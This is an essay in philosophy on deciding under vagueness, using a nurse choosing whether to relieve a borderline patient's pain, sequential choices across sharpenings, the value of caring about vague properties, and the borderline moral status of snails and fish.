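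Suppose a trusted expert tells Ingrid and Paul that a certain snail is conscious. They may agree about how likely the snail is to have each of several kinds of nervous system but disagree about how likely each kind is to make a snail conscious. If so, they should draw different conclusions about the snail's nervous system from the same vague evidence. More information about snails would not necessarily remove the difference.

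### How the information arrived

Even for one person, the right response may depend on how she learned something. Yablo considers two fair coins, one tossed by Al and one by Betty. Suppose a curtain hides both coins after they land, and you then read on a sign that at least one landed heads. The probability that both did is 1/3, as you would get by conditioning. But suppose instead that you see one coin land heads, cannot tell whose it is, and don't see the other. You have again learned that Al's coin or Betty's landed heads, but the probability that both did is now 1/2, because the coin you did not see was as likely to land heads as tails.

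Yablo proposes a rule for such cases called active conditioning. A claim can often be true in more than one way, and an observation may give some indication of which. In the second case, you were as likely to be looking at Al's heads as at Betty's. For each thing the observation might have shown you, you work out how probable *H* would be if it had shown you exactly that. You then average the results, weighting each by how likely it is that the observation showed you that thing.

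The same thing can happen with a vague claim, although Yablo's examples are not about vagueness. The tone could have been fairly loud by being at any level from 2 to 5. If you have only your friend's word for it, your credence in level 4 or 5 should be 0.7. But if the tone your friend heard sounded to her more like level 3 than level 5, she might rightly have a credence of 0.5 in level 4 or 5, even though she also learned that the tone was fairly loud.

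A defender of ordinary conditioning will say that your friend learned more than you did and should condition on all of it. Yablo replies that a full description of what she learned would be bafflingly complex, and that she could hardly have had a credence beforehand in how it bore on the levels. Bacon could answer that she learned a more specific vague proposition that no English sentence expresses. She could then condition on it, but this gives her no practical help, since the only way to tell which proposition she learned may be to see how her credences changed. In that case it would be simpler to start from the new credences, as Jeffrey did.

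## How should one act when it is indeterminate what someone feels?

Omar is waking from an anaesthetic, and Helen, a nurse, has to decide whether to give him pain relief. The drug's side effects will reduce his well-being by 2 units. If he is in pain, the drug will also spare him 10 units of suffering. Compared with leaving him alone, treating him makes him 8 units better off if he is in pain and 2 units worse off if he is not.

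If Helen is simply unsure whether he is in pain, she can weight the two results by her credence that he is. At a credence of 0.5, the expected gain from treating him is 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 2, or 3 units, so she should treat him. The expected gain is positive whenever her credence is above 0.2.

Suppose that Helen knows every precise fact about Omar's brain and body, but it is indeterminate whether he is in pain. Some ways of making "in pain" precise include his state, and others do not.

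| | He is in pain | He is not in pain |
|---|---|---|
| Treat him | +8 | −2 |
| Leave him alone | 0 | 0 |
| Better choice | Treat him | Leave him alone |

The numbers have not changed, but it is no longer obvious how to combine the two columns. An epistemicist thinks one column is correct, so she can combine them as before. A degree theorist may say it is half true that Omar is in pain, count half the benefit and again get +3. A supervaluationist thinks there is no hidden fact to have a credence about, so she needs another way to decide.

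In practice, Helen will rarely be sure that a case is borderline. Suppose her credence is 0.4 that Omar is clearly in pain, 0.4 that he clearly is not, and 0.2 that his case is borderline. The probability of pain is 0.6 on a lenient sharpening and 0.4 on a strict one. Both are above the 0.2 threshold for treatment, so she should treat him either way. Indeterminacy affects her decision only when the probability is above the threshold on one sharpening and below it on another.

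### Choosing a sharpening arbitrarily

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, develops a theory for such choices. His main example, about survival, uses a machine imagined by Peter van Inwagen called the Cabinet. Alpha enters the Cabinet and Omega leaves it, and it is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Alpha, who cares only about himself, must decide whether to pay $100 now so that Omega will receive thousands. The payment is an excellent investment if he is Omega and a waste of money otherwise.

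If Alpha faced this choice many times, with his memory wiped after each, he might always pay, never pay, pay only when Omega's prize was large enough, or sometimes pay and sometimes refuse even for the same prize. Williams explores the last pattern and argues for it by elimination. If survival is what matters to Alpha, never paying treats indeterminate survival as death, and always paying treats it as survival. Williams thinks that setting a minimum prize makes sense only if truth comes in degrees or Alpha's problem is ordinary uncertainty after all.

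On his theory, a choice is permissible if at least one sharpening recommends it, so Helen may treat Omar or leave him alone. She should choose arbitrarily, giving each option a chance equal to the share of sharpenings that recommend it. If three quarters of them count Omar as in pain, she should have a 75 per cent chance of treating him. Someone who criticised her for leaving him alone would be relying on the sharpenings that count Omar as in pain, with no neutral reason for preferring them.

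The theory does not allow compromises. Suppose half a dose has half the benefit and half the side effects, for a net value of +4 if Omar is in pain and −1 if he is not. A full dose is better on the first sharpening and no dose is better on the second, so no sharpening recommends half a dose. Tossing a coin to decide has the same expected values, so the theory rules it out for the same reason. Williams distinguishes tossing a coin from choosing at random, which is a way of choosing either to treat Omar or to leave him alone.

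One objection is that the size of the stakes should matter. If the side effects are only 0.01 units bad, treating Omar nets +9.99 or −0.01, and it seems obvious that Helen should treat him. Yet on the theory she may leave him untreated, because that is better on some sharpenings. Williams could reply that we are imagining a realistic nurse, who would always give some credence to Omar's being clearly in pain. With a drug this harmless, a credence above 0.001 is enough to make treatment better on every sharpening. That explains most of the intuition, but even if Helen were certain that the case was borderline, many people would still think she ought to give the drug, and a degree theorist can easily agree.

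### When one choice follows another

Arbitrary choices cause trouble when they come in a series. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, gives an example with imprecise credences. Someone offers you two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one right after the other. On the first, you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't. On the second, you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't. If you take both, you are certain to gain $5, so it seems irrational to refuse both.

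Refusing the first bet makes sense only if your credence in rain is at least 0.6, and refusing the second only if it is at most 0.4, so nobody with a precise credence would refuse both. But suppose your credence is imprecise and spans 0.1 to 0.8. Then neither bet is clearly good or bad, so it seems you may refuse the first and, a moment later, the second. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people always have precise credences. He considers the reply that you should bet as if your credence were the midpoint, 0.45. But if your evidence is too thin to support an exact credence, he thinks it would be strange for it to support an exact price for every bet. One could object similarly to giving Omar's pain a weight of exactly one half.

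Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that these assumptions about rationality are too strong, and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable series of decisions.

Helen's case can have the same structure. Suppose the drug takes ten minutes to work, and until then she can give an antidote that cancels the pain relief and undoes half the side effects.

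| | He is in pain | He is not in pain |
|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 0 | 0 |
| Treat him | +8 | −2 |
| Treat him, then give the antidote | −1 | −1 |

Once Helen has treated Omar, the antidote makes him 9 units worse off if he is in pain and 1 unit better off if he is not. The sharpenings therefore differ again, this time on whether giving the antidote is better for him. If half of them count him as in pain and she makes two separate random choices, she will treat him and then cancel the treatment a quarter of the time. Treating him and then cancelling the treatment is worse for Omar than doing nothing on every sharpening.

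Williams avoids this result by letting the first choice restrict the second. He imagines a scoreboard that starts with all the sharpenings on it. When Helen treats Omar, she removes those on which treating him was a mistake. Omar is in pain on all the remaining ones, so on all of them she should not give the antidote. It is less clear when she should start a new scoreboard. If she keeps the old one for her next patient, she must also treat anyone in exactly the same state as Omar, which seems fair. If she starts again, she may leave such a patient untreated for no reason.

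In commentary on an earlier version of this theory, Elga raised a second puzzle, about waiting. Suppose that if Helen waits five minutes before deciding, Omar will be 0.1 units better off whatever she then does. Waiting seems obviously right. But Helen knows that she will later choose at random, with an even chance of treating him. On the sharpening where he is in pain, waiting is worth 4 + 0.1 units, which is less than the 8 from treating him now. On the other sharpening, waiting is worth −1 + 0.1, which is less than the 0 from leaving him alone. So on every sharpening, she should not wait.

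Williams agrees that Helen should wait, and offers several ways to fix the theory. On one fix, each sharpening recommends a complete plan for every situation she might face, and the best plan on either sharpening begins with waiting. On a bolder fix, which he calls mind-making, Helen actually forms a belief about Omar when she chooses. If she is assumed to act rationally later, each sharpening assigns probability 1 to her doing what it recommends. Waiting is then worth 8.1 on the first sharpening and 0.1 on the second, and both recommend it.

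If mind-making is right, Helen comes to believe that Omar is in pain, although her evidence supports this no better than the opposite. The belief may harmlessly keep her own choices consistent, but if she writes "patient in pain" in his notes, a colleague may mistake an arbitrary decision for an observation. On the more modest view, the scoreboard only records how Helen has committed herself to act, and she can write that the case was borderline.

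Sarah Moss doubts that earlier choices should restrict later ones. She defends time-slice epistemology, the view that what it is rational for you to do now depends only on your present state of mind. A rule called Caprice permits a series of choices only if a single sharpening recommends the whole series. A rule called Liberal permits any choice that some sharpening recommends at the time, whatever came before. If Helen treats Omar and then gives the antidote, Liberal permits each step, but Caprice forbids the series.

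To see the appeal of Liberal, suppose Helen goes home after treating Omar, and Ben takes over. Ben knows and cares about exactly the same things as Helen, but he has not committed himself to anything. If he may give the antidote, it is hard to see why Helen may not if she is in the same state of mind. Moss also compares such decisions to moral dilemmas, in which someone torn between two duties can side with one and later with the other without learning anything new or being irrational at either time.

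A supporter of Caprice will point out that Omar definitely ends up worse off. Moss can accept that the series of choices is bad without calling either choice irrational. This seems right about Ben, who is not responsible for what Helen decided. But Omar suffers the side effects whoever gives the antidote, so the hospital has a good reason to make its staff stick to the first decision, even if rationality alone does not require it.

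### Pain and painfulness

So far, we have assumed that treating Omar is worth more if he is in pain than if he is not. According to Andrew Bacon's principle of Indifference, a rational person has no preference between two possibilities that differ only on vague matters. Once Helen knows all the precise facts, the two columns of her table differ only in where "pain" begins, so Indifference implies that she should give treatment the same value in both, contrary to our assumption.

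That value could depend on how painful Omar's state is, if painfulness comes in precise degrees. Suppose Helen thinks relieving this much painfulness is worth 5 units. Treating him then nets +3, and she doesn't need to choose a sharpening. If she thinks it is worth only 1 unit, treating him nets −1. Indifference doesn't determine which figure is right, but she gets a definite answer with either one.

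The principle allows Helen to care about pain as a sign of something else. Spencer compares Helen to a skydiver who cares whether an expert packed her parachute. Once the skydiver knows the parachute will open, she has no reason to keep caring who packed it, even if she still doesn't know. Similarly, Helen can care whether Omar is in pain while she is unsure how painful his state is. Once she knows exactly how painful it is, Bacon thinks she should stop caring whether it counts as pain, even if she is still unsure.

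People want happiness, love and friendship for their own sake, and all of these have borderline cases. Bacon accepts the surprising view that only the more specific things underlying them should matter to us for their own sake. He allows someone to care for its own sake about whether a glass is at least 65.7 per cent full, but not about whether it is pretty full. Spencer doubts that rationality treats these two odd concerns so differently.

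Spencer argues that it is rational to care about some vague things for their own sake, but he doesn't think pain is one of them, if it is vague. Suppose Omar's sensation is a borderline pain, and Helen knows exactly how painful it is. If she hopes that it isn't a pain, she is only hoping that the threshold for pain is higher than that. Spencer finds this hope bizarre, and he seems right, because the sensation would feel exactly the same to Omar wherever the threshold was.

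His best examples of vague things that do matter are moral. In one, Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and it is borderline whether he may look away for 31 seconds. Suppose he looks away for that long, and afterwards knows every precise fact about how long he looked away and how negligent this was. He may still worry that he did something wrong, and we would think less of him if he didn't care. Similarly, Spencer says that someone who wants her beliefs to be true does not have to stop wanting this when a belief is about something vague.

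The threshold for pain can matter morally if a duty depends on it. Suppose it is wrong to withhold a cheap drug from someone in pain, but not from someone who isn't. If Helen withheld the drug from Omar, she may want to know whether he was in pain because she worries that she wronged him. A more plausible rule would tie her duty to how painful his state was, but it could still be vague how painful a state must be before she has to treat it. Dougherty (2013) discusses this kind of vagueness in *Vague Value*. You may rescue a friend instead of a few strangers, but not instead of a huge crowd, and no exact number seems to mark the limit.

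### Borderline moral status

Spencer's argument about pain works if Omar determinately feels something with a precise degree of painfulness. At an earlier stage of waking up, it might be indeterminate whether he was conscious at all. It would then be much less bizarre to hope that he wasn't, even for someone who knew every detail of his brain activity. Most people think this brain activity matters to Omar because there is something it is like for him. If consciousness is vague and the only precise facts are physical, Indifference implies that it is irrational to care about consciousness for its own sake. That seems a better reason to reject Indifference than to stop caring about consciousness.

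Omar's moral status is not in doubt, however. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers argues, with some qualifications, that only beings with the capacity for consciousness matter morally for their own sake. He does not think they must also be capable of pleasure or suffering. Omar has the capacity for consciousness even when he is deeply unconscious. A snail might be a borderline case of having it. If so, and if Chalmers's principle is determinately true, the snail does not determinately have moral status. To conclude that its moral status is borderline, one must add that the capacity for consciousness is enough for moral status.

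Some philosophers would draw the more radical conclusion that sentience is not morally relevant. In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, Dung discusses an argument that physicalism makes it indeterminate which beings are sentient, by which he means capable of conscious experience, and that something indeterminate in this way cannot be morally relevant. He defends the relevance of sentience against this argument and against François Kammerer's argument from the unreliability of introspection. The claim that such indeterminacy rules out moral relevance needs more support. Darryl's duty to his daughter is real even though its limits are vague, so vague boundaries alone do not stop something from mattering.

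Indeterminate moral status could affect many more individuals than Omar's borderline pain. On Papineau's view, it may be unsettled whether "conscious" refers to a physical property of human brains or to a form of organisation that very different brains could share. If other mammals have both the property and the organisation, but fish have only the organisation, it could be indeterminate whether any fish is conscious. Suppose that a gentler method of slaughter costs 2 units per fish and prevents 10 units of suffering per fish if fish are conscious. For a million fish, the net benefit is 8 million units if they are conscious and −2 million if they are not.

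Applied here, Williams's theory allows a fish farmer to choose either sharpening, and the farmer will be tempted to choose the cheaper one. Choosing at random is supposed to prevent this bias, but nobody could tell from one decision whether the farmer had chosen at random. Giving the fish half weight is not recommended under any sharpening, though it might seem fairer. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams surveys three broad approaches to moral decisions under indeterminacy and says it is too early to know which is correct.

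### What more evidence can do

These theories differ on what Helen should do in a borderline case, but they can imply the same thing about when she should look for more evidence. Suppose her credence is 0.1 that Omar is clearly in pain, 0.3 that his case is borderline and 0.6 that he is clearly not in pain. She could learn which of the three is true from a scan. With the values in her original table, the scan is worth having on both sharpenings.

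| | Strict sharpening | Lenient sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that he is in pain | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Expected value of treating him without a scan | −1 | +2 |
| Best expected value without a scan | 0 (leave him alone) | +2 (treat him) |
| Best expected value with a scan | +0.8 | +3.2 |
| What the scan adds | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Whether Helen should treat Omar without a scan depends on the sharpening. But on every sharpening, she should order a scan if it would make him worse off by less than 0.8 units, because she might learn that he is a clear case.

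If the scan shows that his case is borderline, Helen can't find out whether he is in pain by scanning him again. Epistemicists think there is a fact about whether he is, but not one that a scan could reveal. If Bacon is right, a finer scan may still be useful for measuring painfulness more exactly, which would reduce Helen's uncertainty about a precise matter. The hospital could also tell its staff to treat everyone whose reading is above a certain number. Helen would then know what to do, but the number, like a laboratory's threshold for hearing, would not show where pain begins.
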